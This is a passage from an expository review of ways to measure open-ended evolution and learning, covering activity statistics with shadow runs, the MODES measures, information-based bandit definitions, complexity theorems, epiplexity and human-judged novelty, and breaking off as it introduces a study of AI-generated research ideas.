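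Channon, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, describes the repaired test. After every snapshot, the shadow population becomes an exact copy of the real one again, and then evolves under random selection until the next snapshot. Each component's counter now measures how much better it did than luck:

a_i^N(t) = the sum up to time t of (Δ_i^R − Δ_i^S), if component i exists in the real run at time t

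Here Δ^R is 1 if the component is present in the real run, and Δ^S is 1 if it is present in the shadow. In the example, suppose P was also present in the shadow at three of its five snapshots, Q at one of its four and S at one of its two. Their normalised activities are 2, 3 and 1. The median is 2, and unlike the mean, it can't keep rising because of one component that never disappears.

For a component with no effect on survival, pluses and minuses are equally likely, so its counter follows a random walk around zero. Channon uses this to set the threshold for success. He takes the most negative value that any counter reaches, drops the minus sign, and counts a component as newly adaptive only the first time its counter exceeds that number. In Geb no counter fell as low as −30, so he set the threshold at 30.

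Geb passed again, this time with a rising median, but that verdict describes the typical run. Of the 20 new runs, three effectively died out and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon attributes these failures to the small population, which is plausible, but anyone judging whether Geb is open-ended should probably mention that a quarter of its runs were not.

A more awkward problem is that nobody can say what most of Geb's adaptations are, although the statistics show that it keeps producing them. Channon could explain the first successful agents, which turn in tight circles while fighting and mating, and the "rebels" that evolved to attack them. But later agents have networks too complicated for him to interpret, and he couldn't describe their behavior even after watching them.

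### The four MODES measures

Shadow runs are hard to build, because the programmer has to find every point at which selection acts. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox*, proposed a simpler filter in 2019. They label every individual at some moment, wait t generations, and keep only the components that still have living descendants. They then calculate four measures from the components that pass this persistence filter:

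- Change is the number of components that were not among those that passed at the previous check.
- Novelty is the number that have never passed before. A population that alternates between two old forms shows change but no novelty.
- Complexity is the largest number of useful sites in any genome. A site is useful if disabling it lowers the organism's fitness.
- Ecology is the Shannon entropy of the population, −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), where P(c) is the share belonging to component c. Two equally common components give 1 bit and four give 2 bits, while a population dominated by one component gives almost nothing.

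Dolson and her co-authors think a yes-or-no verdict has been unproductive and prefer to ask how far a system shows each quality. They tested the measures on two well-understood systems: a standard model of evolving strings of zeros and ones, and Avida, a world of self-copying programs. As a good measure of complexity should show, complexity in Avida kept rising when programs earned extra running time for solving logic problems, but rose, fell and levelled off without those problems.

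The novelty results are less reassuring. Of nine versions of the string model, only the one with a high mutation rate still reliably produced novelty at the end. Dolson and colleagues explain that frequent mutation let drift preserve new lineages for longer than t generations. Some drift therefore passed the filter and counted as novelty. The high-mutation version also reached lower complexity than the baseline.

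A longer filter would remove more drift, but in a population of N asexual individuals without selection, it typically takes about 2N generations for everyone to descend from a single ancestor, and sometimes much longer. The experiments on strings used a filter of N generations. Dolson and her co-authors mostly regard the weaker filtering as an advantage, since drift is part of evolution. Channon replies in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* that persistence alone cannot adequately replace a shadow run, which is meant to remove persistence that has nothing to do with adaptation. Channon is right if the judge wants to separate drift from discovery, while the MODES measures are more useful for comparing versions of one system.

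### Channon's five steps

Channon's 2024 paper combines the older statistics with newer ideas in a procedure for testing for "Tokyo Type 1" open-ended evolution. This is the first of Packard and colleagues' four categories of open-ended evolution, and its definition uses the word "interesting". Channon makes that word measurable by equating it with new adaptations, accumulating success and growing complexity.

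1. Calculate total activity without a shadow run. If it is bounded, stop. By Channon's account, only three self-contained systems had passed by 2024: life on Earth, Geb and an artificial ecosystem by Pichler.

2. Build a shadow that resets after each snapshot, and calculate the normalised activity of every component.

3. Assign a class. To pass, a system needs new activity that stays positive, and normalised total and median activity that are both unbounded. Geb was the only artificial system that had done this.

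4. Check whether complexity can keep growing. Every computer has a limited memory, so diversity and complexity always hit a ceiling. The researcher raises the limits, for example by enlarging the world, and checks whether the ceiling rises each time.

5. Measure how fast the ceiling rises.

Geb passes the fourth step but does poorly on the fifth, because its complexity grows only with the logarithm of its limits. Channon extrapolates to a world with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents, each with up to 160 million neurons, and calculates that the most complex agent would use about 53 genes, compared with roughly 20,000 in a nematode worm. A system can therefore pass the formal test for open-endedness and still develop complexity very slowly.

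The first step is only a quick screen, and some uninteresting systems can pass it. When Bedau and colleagues set Echo's mutation rate near zero, a single genotype filled the world and its counter rose by one at every step. Total activity therefore grew in proportion to time, which meets the definition of "unbounded" even though nothing was evolving. The shadow behaved exactly the same way, so subtracting its activity removed the effect.

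The full test has held up better. Channon reports that Stout and Spector tried in 2005 to fool it with deliberately unlifelike systems, including populations that only drifted and others whose goals changed at regular intervals. The test classified none of them as unbounded.

### The Tree of Life Simulation

In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (March 2026), de Pinho and Sinapayen applied the first three steps to a simulation that Sinapayen had written. Its agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, where they move, eat one another and clone themselves. They inherit traits such as speed, lifespan, number of offspring and the sensors they use to detect prey. The simulation produces visible branches that resemble species. The components were "genes", meaning particular trait values, such as a speed of 3.

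The simulation ran 20 times, for two million steps each time. On the first step of the test, total activity looked unbounded in eight runs, bounded in four and unclear in the other eight. No run passed the third step of the test. New activity was zero most of the time, and normalised total and median activity were bounded and fell below zero.

The first result is weak evidence for open-endedness, since a few trait values that never disappear would be enough to produce it. The second clearly fails the test, but its negative numbers need explaining. The counters should scatter around zero if selection had no effect, and be positive if it helped components last. de Pinho and Sinapayen suggest that most components may exist only in the shadow, where random selection allows more diversity. But under the formula, a component that is absent from the real run adds nothing to the total. The negative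 numbers would have to come from trait values that come and go in the real run and are present more often in the shadow.

The negative values also make it harder to pass the test for new activity. The threshold depends on the lowest counter, and in the run the paper presents as typical, even the median counter ended far below zero. A new gene would have needed a surplus larger than that deficit to register. The zero new activity and the falling totals may therefore have the same cause, and shouldn't count as two independent signs that evolution had stopped.

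de Pinho and Sinapayen conclude that the simulation doesn't seem to be open-ended at the level of genes. They add that it might pass with individuals or species as the components, or with a larger map or more energy.

### Counting problems that a system invents and solves

AI researchers have used a simpler count. Enhanced POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues published in 2020, generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and trains the walkers at the same time. Its measure is the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A new course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced so far and a walker later solves it. The count kept climbing in Enhanced POET but slowed in the original POET, which had a more limited way of describing courses.

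This count rewards a system for posing new problems as well as solving them, as Stanley and his co-authors would want. But it has no baseline for chance, and the designers decide which scores mean "too easy", "too hard" and "solved". A new kind of obstacle and a rougher version of an old one also each add one to the count.

### What someone still has to choose

None of these methods requires an opinion about the results, but the researcher has to make several decisions before there are any results.

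The choice of components affects the results most. Channon rejected whole genotypes for Geb because their length varies and many differences between them have no effect. He tried complete growth rules, but these also contained many harmless variations, so he settled on parts of rules. His reasons are good, but they depend on detailed knowledge of Geb, and an outsider with the same data might have chosen differently. Bedau and his co-authors acknowledge that one system can belong to different classes at different levels, such as genes and bodies.

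They also anticipated Ackley's warning about units fixed in advance, which they call the emergence problem. They think the problem may be limited because a big change at one level usually shows up at others. For instance, a count of cell types would have jumped when multicellular life began.

Reading the curves takes judgement too. de Pinho and Sinapayen classified theirs by eye but recommend a more systematic method. In 2001 Channon wrote that the normalised median in his first test of Geb appeared to be bounded, but in 2006, discussing what seems to be the same run, he wrote that no firm conclusion was possible. Dolson and her co-authors advise fitting several mathematical curves to the data and checking whether the best-fitting one has a limit. That makes the reading repeatable, though the researcher still picks the curves.

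A system can satisfy a formal criterion and still disappoint everyone who looks at it. Channon's 2001 paper mentions an early case in which Nehaniv defined open-ended evolution as unbounded growth in a measure of complexity, then showed that a trivial system met his definition.

Arend Hintze built another such system in 2019, the one whose entities are all statistically much alike. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) describes how it works. Each agent starts at the centre of a grid and follows a genome made of the instructions left, right and forward. It earns points for every square it crosses, and more if few other agents cross that square. Hintze measured complexity as the size of a genome after a standard program had compressed it, and diversity as the number of edits needed to turn one genome into another. Both grew, and he argued that the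 model met all the proposed requirements for open-ended evolution. He concluded that researchers should stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake and find better definitions of complexity and diversity.

His measure of complexity has an obvious weakness, because random sequences compress badly. A long, aimless path scores higher than a long, orderly one.

Taylor disputes that Hintze's model meets the requirements, and also objects to the conclusion, because reaching some level of complexity is a different research goal from continuing to innovate. Tierra, the early world of evolving code, produced complex and diverse programs in its first generations and then stopped innovating, and that failure started the field. Taylor calls Hintze's model "exploratory" because it searches one fixed space of paths and can never open up a new space. Each gene directly represents a movement, and the model's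 world has no physics through which a gene could acquire a different effect.

Taylor's diagnosis is convincing, but he reached it by examining how the model works. No curve would have shown that the space of paths was fixed. His distinction between exploring a space and expanding it also requires someone to decide where one space ends and another begins, which is easy with three instructions and much harder with a large AI system.

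### Measures made for one system

In *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2024), Stepney and Hickinbotham argue that an open-ended system will eventually move outside any model of its behaviour, and so outside any measure based on that model. They conclude that researchers should concentrate on understanding the mechanisms that produce open-endedness rather than trying to quantify it.

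Stepney and Hickinbotham studied eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which strings of code react with one another and parasites evolve to exploit the rest. They first applied general measures, mainly a version of evolutionary activity that excludes neutral change. They then designed further measures specifically to analyse some of the innovations that had appeared in the arms race with the parasites. They argue that any study of an open-ended system will need this second stage. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) summarise the approach in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*.

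Hughes and colleagues disagree with an earlier version of the argument and hold that quantifying open-endedness is possible and important. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because if normalised activity keeps rising for a million steps, the system has kept producing adaptations of the kind counted. The argument they dispute is stronger when the curve goes flat, because the system may have run out of new adaptations or may have begun producing a kind that nobody is counting. General statistics can't distinguish these cases. To find out which had happened in the Tree of Life Simulation, someone would have to look at what its agents were doing late in the 20 runs and, if they found something new, devise a way to count it.

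## Measuring useful information instead of surprise

Novel and learnable behaviour doesn't necessarily make an agent better at anything, so Zhu and Van Roy measure useful information instead. They call an environment open-ended if an agent can keep improving only by learning more about it, and there is always more to learn. A policy that drifts at random gets no credit, because its expected reward doesn't rise.

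### The bit-equivalent

The definition covers bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. The reward depends on the action, on chance and on facts about the environment (θ) that the agent doesn't know at first. The agent's choices never change the environment.

The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs in order to reach it:

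B_ρ = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the environment θ and the action A. It measures how much an observer could learn about the environment from the agent's action, and it is zero if the agent chooses without regard to θ. Zhu and Van Roy measure it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

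Suppose a laboratory has a machine with eight settings and doesn't know which works best. A technician needs no information to always use the third setting, but has to know which of the eight is best to always use that one. Three yes-or-no answers are enough to find out. They provide at most three bits, which is ln 8 or about 2.08 nats, so no reward from this machine can have a bit-equivalent above 2.08 nats.

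To judge a whole run, Zhu and Van Roy find the bit-equivalent of the expected reward at each step and average these values over the first T steps. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T, and an agent that does so achieves open-ended learning. The machine with eight settings isn't open-ended because its average can't exceed 2.08 nats.

The ceiling depends on the number of actions, not on how much there is to know. If each setting's quality can be any number between 0 and 1 and the machine gives exact readings, a single trial reveals infinitely many digits. By the usual measure the agent gains infinite information, but hardly any of it helps in choosing a setting.

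An unlimited supply of actions doesn't guarantee open-endedness either. A laboratory might test random compounds one after another, where no compound gives a clue about the next, and keep using the best so far. After T tests, it only has to remember which compound won, which takes at most ln T nats, or 13.8 nats after a million tests and 27.6 after a trillion. If the compounds' qualities follow a normal distribution, the best one keeps improving forever, though ever more slowly. The definition still excludes this laboratory, because the information it has to remember grows logarithmically rather than linearly. Zhu and Van Roy also prove that several other standard bandit problems don't meet the definition.

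### A bandit that always has more to learn

Their positive example is the "insatiable linear bandit". It has infinitely many switches, and at each step the agent turns on any finite number of them. Each switch has a fixed hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. The reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, plus noise. An agent with no information about the values should leave every switch off, since turning one on lowers the reward by 1 on average.

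About 16% of the switches have positive values. An agent that knew the sign of a switch would turn it on only if it was positive, and would gain on average

0 × P(negative) + E[value if positive] × P(positive) = φ(1) − Φ(−1) ≈ 0.242 − 0.159 ≈ 0.083

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to the left of a point. Learning the sign takes about 0.44 nats, the entropy of an event with a probability of 16%. This is an upper bound on the cost, because there may be a cheaper way to earn the same reward. Zhu and Van Roy also prove a lower bound of 2 nats for every unit of expected reward. To reach an expected reward of 10, then, an agent needs at least 20 nats, and the signs of 121 switches, worth about 53 nats, are enough. Because of the lower bound, every further unit of reward requires more information, and the supply of switches never ends.

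Some standard algorithms fail in an environment like this. Thompson sampling draws a random guess about all the hidden values from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if the guess were true. About 16% of the untried switches look positive in any guess, so the algorithm would turn on infinitely many switches, most of them harmful. An agent that considers only the first 100 switches avoids this but can never use more than 100 ln 2 (about 69) nats of information. Zhu and Van Roy prove that Thompson sampling succeeds if the agent starts with a few switches and considers more of them on a suitable schedule. They also prove that no agent can make the average grow faster than linearly.

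### Whoever writes the reward function

The proofs cover only bandits, but in research one result often makes the next experiment possible. Zhu and Van Roy name changing environments as the main case still to be covered. Calculating a bit-equivalent also requires a probability for every possible environment, and nobody has those probabilities for a year-old research system.

Taken literally, the condition would exclude every system with a finite range of outputs. A program that writes reports of exactly 1,000 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a ceiling of 1,000 × ln 100,000, or about 11,500 nats. The ceiling could be far higher than the system would ever reach in practice, so a judge would do better to ask whether the bit-equivalent is still growing than whether it will grow forever.

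The reward function matters more. Zhu and Van Roy show that rewards needn't be unlimited, using a version of the switches in which a smooth curve squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. They prove that an expected reward of ρ has a bit-equivalent of at least 2 ln(1/(1−ρ)) − 2 ln 2. Raising the expected reward from 0.99 to 0.999 increases this minimum by 4.6 nats, as does raising it from 0.999 to 0.9999. The environment is therefore still open-ended, even though an agent at 0.999 can gain at most 0.001 more, however long it runs. Negligible improvements in reward count towards open-endedness, much as negligible increases in surprise count as novelty.

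Suppose that, in a variant that isn't in the paper, the designer makes the reward equal to the total, up to a maximum of 10. An agent that knew the values could turn on positive switches one by one until the total passed 10. Describing that choice takes a finite amount of information on average, so the bit-equivalent has an upper limit and the environment is no longer open-ended. This change comes only from what the designer values, since the switches are the same in both variants.

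The bit-equivalent can therefore be used without an outside observer only because someone has already defined what counts as better. For a Go-playing program, the reward comes from the rules of the game. For the automated research system, someone would have to decide what a result is worth, and rewarding correct theorems could lead to a different verdict than rewarding theorems that other people use.

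### Complexity that doesn't fall back

Other definitions don't use rewards and are based on whether a system's states keep getting more complex. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) starts from a simple version, in which a system is open-ended with respect to a measure of complexity if it will always go on to reach a more complex state.

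One such measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. They point out that a program that lists all strings in order satisfies the definition, so they add the stronger condition that complexity must not drop significantly along the way. Listing the whole numbers fails this condition, because a short program can output a 1 followed by a million zeros, even though that number comes after many more complex ones.

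Kolmogorov complexity is also highest for random strings. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues replace it with measures that are low for random strings. One is sophistication, which splits a short description of an object into two parts, a program that captures the object's structure and the patternless data left over, and measures only the length of the program. A random string has almost no sophistication because its program only has to print the data.

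They then consider deterministic systems that a computer could simulate. Such a system is "adapted" at times when a short program can work out the environment from the system's state. Their main theorem is that if the complexity of the adapted states grows in the strong sense, no algorithm can list all the times at which the system is adapted, and any algorithm can identify only finitely many of them.

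The proof relies on short descriptions. If an algorithm could list the adaptation times, anyone could describe the millionth adapted state by giving the system, the algorithm and the number one million. The system and algorithm never change, so their part of the description has a fixed size. Whenever the number has no pattern, the state's sophistication falls back to nearly that size. This keeps happening, so complexity can't grow in the strong sense.

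The same argument applies to a program's complete output, because an algorithm can list the times of all its steps. No closed, deterministic program can therefore be strongly open-ended over its whole run. It could qualify only for a selection of its states, at times that no algorithm could list. The paper's one example of a strongly open-ended system, adapted from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, searches for programs that run as long as possible before stopping. This search would require solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

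The theorem describes what kind of system could qualify but doesn't give a judge a test to run. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain a further obstacle in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Every formal proof system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, above which it can't prove how sophisticated a particular string is, even though strings that sophisticated exist. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that their result holds for every adequate measure of complexity, but they acknowledge that a known way of generating "deep" strings may contradict this.

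### Running longer than a closed system could

*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) offers conditions that a computer can check, at least in very small systems. It uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its own value and its two neighbours' values. There are 256 such rules. A row of seven cells has 2⁷ = 128 possible states, so under a fixed rule it must start repeating within 128 steps.

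Adams and colleagues divide a world into an "organism" and an environment, and let the organism's rule change over time. The organism is open-ended if it both goes longer without repeating than an isolated row of the same width could and follows a path that no single fixed rule would produce. They tested three ways of changing the rule and counted how many of the sampled runs met both conditions.

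| Cells in the organism | Rule depends on organism and environment | Rule depends on environment only | Rule changes at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02% | 42.47% | 7.42% |
| 5 | 3.41% | 10.43% | 2.76% |
| 7 | 1.06% | 0.70% | 0.0005% |

The second and third methods do well only in the smallest worlds, and with eight cells they produced no qualifying runs. The first method holds up better, and its rate in seven-cell organisms rose to 5.34% when the environment was two and a half times as wide as the organism. Adams and colleagues conclude that, of these mechanisms, only rules that depend on a system's own state scale up.

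That is interesting evidence about mechanisms, but the definition sets a low bar for open-endedness, because "unbounded" means only going longer without repeating than an isolated organism could. The world in the first method is deterministic and finite. It has seven cells each for organism and environment, and eight bits for the organism's current rule, so it has 2²² possible states and must repeat within about 4.2 million steps.

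Whether a system meets the condition about fixed rules also depends on which fixed rules the judge considers. Adams and colleagues use the condition to exclude a strip cut from a larger automaton, because one fixed rule generates the whole automaton. But their own organism and environment together also follow a single fixed rule, though a more complicated one. They acknowledge that the comparison should perhaps include any fixed rule, and that fewer runs might then count as innovative.

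López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, build on both approaches with a score, Ω, that works on larger systems. They watch a network of 100 on-off nodes for a million steps and record each cycle it falls into. They multiply each cycle's length by the time spent in it, add the results, and divide by the square of the number of steps. A network stuck in one short cycle scores close to zero. So does one that never returns to an earlier state, because the score counts only new patterns that recur. A laboratory that never repeated a result would therefore score zero unless someone first grouped its results into kinds. López-Díaz and colleagues say the score depends on the chosen variables and time window, and they don't offer it as a stand-alone test.

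### An observer with unlimited computing power

Hughes and colleagues suggest that all reasonable observers come to predict as Solomonoff induction does. If so, their shared verdict on whether a system is open-ended depends on how that method works.

Solomonoff induction starts from every possible computer program. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines the starting probability M(x) of a string x as the chance that a universal computer produces output beginning with x when coin tosses determine its program. A particular 100-bit program has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so shorter programs carry more weight. If a 100-bit program and a 110-bit program both fit the data so far but predict different continuations, the shorter one counts 1,024 times as much. To predict what comes next, the observer discards the programs that don't fit the data and takes a weighted average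 of the others' predictions.

Suppose a program p, |p| bits long, generates a system's whole output without real randomness or outside input. Let M_t be the probability of the first t artifacts. M_t never rises as t grows, because new artifacts can only rule out programs. It also never falls below 2^(−|p|), because no artifact rules out p. M_t therefore converges to a limit L greater than zero.

After t artifacts, the observer gives everything from there up to artifact T a probability of M_T/M_t. Since M_T is never below L,

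probability of the correct artifact T, given the first t ≥ L/M_t

The right-hand side approaches 1 as t grows, and it doesn't depend on T. Once it reaches 0.99, the observer assigns at least 99% probability to the correct answer for every future artifact. If the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, no future artifact can have a loss above about 0.01.

The system might still formally count as novel. For an observer who stops learning at time t, the losses could keep rising towards a ceiling without reaching it, and any increase satisfies the definition's strict inequality. But the ceiling falls towards zero as t grows. If the judge requires increases of some fixed minimum size, however small, every closed deterministic program eventually fails. Hughes and colleagues give the related example of an oracle who already knows the perfect strategy for Go and so finds nothing novel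 in AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program.

According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence is at most about 1.4 times the length, in bits, of a program that generates it. If AlphaZero's code and the rules of Go took up 100 kilobytes, the ideal observer would mispredict at most about 1.1 million bits over the endless sequence of strategies.

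The same bound allows much more surprise for a large system. If the program and its stored data took up a terabyte, the limit would be about 11 trillion errors. If the system wrote a gigabyte a day, the ideal observer could in principle mispredict every bit for nearly four years before reaching that limit. Its verdict might therefore come too late for a laboratory deciding on next year's budget.

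Real randomness changes the result. The same work proves that the ideal observer's predictions come to match the true probabilities of any computable random process, but they can't do better than that, so a random walk driven by real coin tosses stays as novel as before. A walk driven by a pseudorandom number generator, a short program whose output looks random, would look the same to ordinary observers. But it loses its novelty for the ideal observer, who eventually identifies the generator and its starting value.

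This makes the ideal observer a poor reference. It would accept truly random drift as open-ended but would eventually find almost nothing new in a closed simulation of evolution, however inventive. It would usually judge AI systems the same way as the simulation. As Finzi and colleagues note, programs that sample from a model normally use pseudorandom numbers, which makes the whole process deterministic. A research system that runs physical experiments or reads new papers receives outside information, so the argument doesn't cover it directly.

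Nobody can be this observer. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* explains that a computer can approach M from below but can't calculate it in finite time. Two observers who used different universal computers would also start with different weights, and their error bounds would differ only by a constant, though it can be large. People who find AlphaZero's strategies new do so because they can't do its computations in their heads.

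### Observers with a computing budget

Finzi and colleagues make that limit part of the measurement. Their observer may use only programs that run within a given time. Among these it picks the program P that makes the following total as small as possible:

length of P in bits + expected number of bits needed to encode the data using P

For the best program, the first part is the data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), which measures the structure this observer can extract. The second part, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to the observer.

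Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the output of a good pseudorandom generator provably has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer with a realistic computing budget. Pseudorandom static therefore scores like real static, although the ideal observer would distinguish the two. Epiplexity also stays suitably small for the random walk, however far it wanders, because a very short program describes the walk as well as possible.

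Their experiments show the same separation. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell automaton after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly, and the data had little entropy or epiplexity. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity low. Under rule 54, the models improved slowly as they learned more structure, and both quantities were substantial. The programs that generate the three datasets are about equally short, so program length wouldn't have distinguished them.

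A judge can roughly estimate epiplexity from a training run by adding up how far the loss for each token was above its final value. If a model trains on a million tokens and its loss averages half a bit per token above its final value, it has absorbed about 500,000 bits of structure. Finzi and colleagues call this a heuristic and also give a more rigorous method, which typically takes two to ten times as long.

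Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity for choosing training data, not for detecting open-endedness, but the laboratory could train a model on its system's results and check whether the epiplexity kept growing as results accumulated. This would expose a system that had been drifting or producing noise. But growth alone wouldn't prove that the system was still producing new kinds of results. For data that follow the usual scaling laws, Finzi and colleagues derive that with unlimited computing the epiplexity of D tokens grows in proportion to D^(1−β), where β describes how fast the loss falls with more training data. If β were 0.3, ten times as much text from an unchanging source would have about five times the epiplexity. The laboratory would therefore need to compare its system's growth with that of a source known to be unchanging.

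Epiplexity also doesn't measure usefulness, as Finzi and colleagues stress. A model may learn a great deal of structure that doesn't help with any task its users care about. Epiplexity depends on how the data is presented as well. When the researchers trained models on chess games, putting the final board position before the moves gave higher epiplexity than putting it after, although the games were the same.

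More computing can raise or lower the measured epiplexity. In another experiment with rule 54, epiplexity at first rose with the computing budget, as the models learned to recognise moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Past a certain budget it dropped abruptly. The best model could now apply the rule step by step, probably because it had found the short program behind the patterns, and it no longer needed information about the patterns themselves. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon in natural data, where more computing usually reveals more structure. If it happened with the laboratory's results, a judge with a larger computer would report less structure than a judge with a smaller one, even though the first judge would predict the results better.

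## Using people as the reference

A formal criterion still needs someone to choose its components, its reward function or its computing budget. A judge could rely on people more directly by asking them whether a system's results still surprise them and teach them something. In artificial life, people's impressions have already outweighed a formal test. Geb passed the strictest version of the activity test, but Stanley and colleagues write that anyone watching such worlds could see creatures learning to chase one another and little else exciting. Researchers then began to question what the test was measuring.

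### Whether the judgement is subjective

In *The Role of Subjectivity in the Evaluation of Open-Endedness*, a 2016 workshop presentation, Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros argued that subjectivity has a role in judging whether a system is open-ended. Stepney (2016), in *Open Ended Evolution workshop*, describes a thought experiment from Stanley's talk. Suppose everyone agreed on a measure of complexity, and a computer searched all strings of a given length for the most complex one, then all strings one symbol longer, and so on. The sequence would never end, and some definitions would count it as open-ended. Stanley claimed that people wouldn't find it interesting without some story about how the strings were discovered.

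Some of the audience said they would be interested in the strings. Stepney adds that a work of art can fascinate someone who knows nothing about how the artist made it. She also points out that the search would never work in practice. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 zeros and ones, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. In her view, the results of a real process are interesting partly because of the story of how it avoided such a search.

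Specialists in the room had heard the same description but disagreed about whether the strings were interesting. Their disagreement supports Stanley's claim better than the example does, but it also makes people less attractive as a reference, since they can't settle a question they disagree on.

Packard and colleagues want a more objective substitute for "interesting". They cite a patent study by Bedau and co-authors, in which a new cluster of technologies counts as interesting if it is statistically significant enough for a learning algorithm to detect. This is a definite measure, but people had already filtered the data, because inventors usually patent only what they think is worth protecting. The same algorithm might detect clusters that nobody cares about in the unfiltered output of a program.

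Hughes and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a definition based on an observer rules out objective claims. They reply that the verdict becomes objective, and measurable, once someone has fixed the observer. Similarly, whether a book is too hard depends on the reader, but a teacher can measure how many ten-year-olds at a particular school understand it. (Their other reply, that reasonable observers will converge on Solomonoff induction, has the problems described in the previous section.)

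The reply is sound. It helps two laboratories with opposite verdicts find out whether they disagree about the system or have only chosen different observers, but it doesn't settle which observer they should use. Hughes and colleagues prefer people because the aim is to produce artifacts that people value, which also greatly narrows the search.

Under the formal definition, a person makes predictions and the judge measures the errors, whereas in Stanley's argument a person decides what is interesting. A random walk passes the formal test, although someone watching it would probably call it boring within a minute. Asking people what interests them can therefore exclude such drift, but the judge then reports an opinion instead of a measured error.

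### Which people to ask

Hughes and colleagues compare two people watching AlphaZero learn to play Go. It surprises an average player earlier in training than it surprises an expert. The average player also eventually stops learning from it, because its style becomes too unusual to use in their own games. If the judge asked both about the second half of training, the average player might say that the system had become incomprehensible while the expert was still learning from it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a system stays open-ended only as long as it can "educate" its observers.

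Experts also know more about what already exists. Soros and colleagues describe the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to one person and ideas that are new in history. A newcomer who rates an automated research system may give high marks to a method that specialists abandoned twenty years ago. The laboratory presumably cares about what is new to the field when it decides next year's budget, so it needs specialists. For an educational program, the ideas only need to be new to the student.

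People's limited reading time and memory also affect their judgment. English Wikipedia has about seven million articles, and someone who read twenty a day would need more than 900 years to finish, so even a fixed snapshot would supply unfamiliar articles for that reader's whole life. Forgetting adds to this, because an article read ten years ago can seem new again. Hughes and colleagues suspect that AI models trained on fixed datasets can seem open-ended to people for this reason. In a narrow subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader would run out of articles much sooner. Forgetting also breaks learnability, as an earlier section explained. A judge who asks only whether the reader was surprised may therefore mistake a large, finite collection for an open-ended system. A judge who also tests whether the reader's predictions are improving may notice the problem.

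The observer can also be a group. Hughes and colleagues say that human technology remains open-ended for humanity because people compress knowledge into forms that fit in their collective memory. Engineers collectively understand every part of an aircraft, though no single engineer does. Anyone who uses "people" as the observer should therefore specify whether they mean each person or all people together.

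### How to collect the judgements

The most direct method is a prediction test. The novelty condition requires freezing a person's knowledge. Researchers can't do that, but they can give different people different amounts to read.

Suppose the laboratory has 300 results in chronological order. It recruits researchers with similar training and randomly assigns them to read the first 50, the first 100 or the first 200. Everyone then answers the same questions about later results that none of them has seen, choosing the true finding from four plausible ones. The error rates might look like this:

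| Results read | Wrong answers about results 201–220 | Wrong answers about results 281–300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 50% | 60% |
| 1–100 | 42% | 54% |
| 1–200 | 30% | 45% |

In these invented figures, errors increase from left to right, which is evidence of novelty, and decrease from top to bottom, which is evidence of learnability. The laboratory could also check for drift by adding a group that reads only the last few results before number 201.

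The test depends on the quality of its wrong answers. If the person writing them made them more convincing for the later results, the table would show novelty that wasn't there. The test also takes a lot of people's time. To reliably distinguish an error rate of 45% from one of 50%, each group has to give roughly 1,600 answers about each set of results, so each group needs at least 80 people answering 20 questions each, after reading up to 200 research papers.

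Ratings take less work, since a person can read one artifact and give it a score. But people's standards change. A mathematician who has just seen fifty clever proofs may give the fifty-first a lower score even though it is just as original. The judge can reduce this problem by removing the dates and presenting early and late artifacts in random order.

A judge can also watch what people choose. On Picbreeder, a website that Secretan and colleagues described in 2008, visitors select the computer-generated images they like. The site then produces variations on those images, and other visitors can continue from the published results. Nobody has to define what makes a picture interesting. Hughes and colleagues similarly suggest collecting human feedback on novelty and learnability.

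On Picbreeder, though, people's choices also determine what comes next. If the images stay interesting, the visitors deserve much of the credit, so the result doesn't show what the software could do alone. To judge an autonomous system, researchers should collect people's choices after the run. They could show people pairs of early and late artifacts and ask which they would rather see developed further.

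### When people rated research ideas

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto ran a large test of novelty ratings in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one research idea each, and had the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same seven topics. An AI model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style to hide where they came from, and 79 researchers then reviewed them blind.

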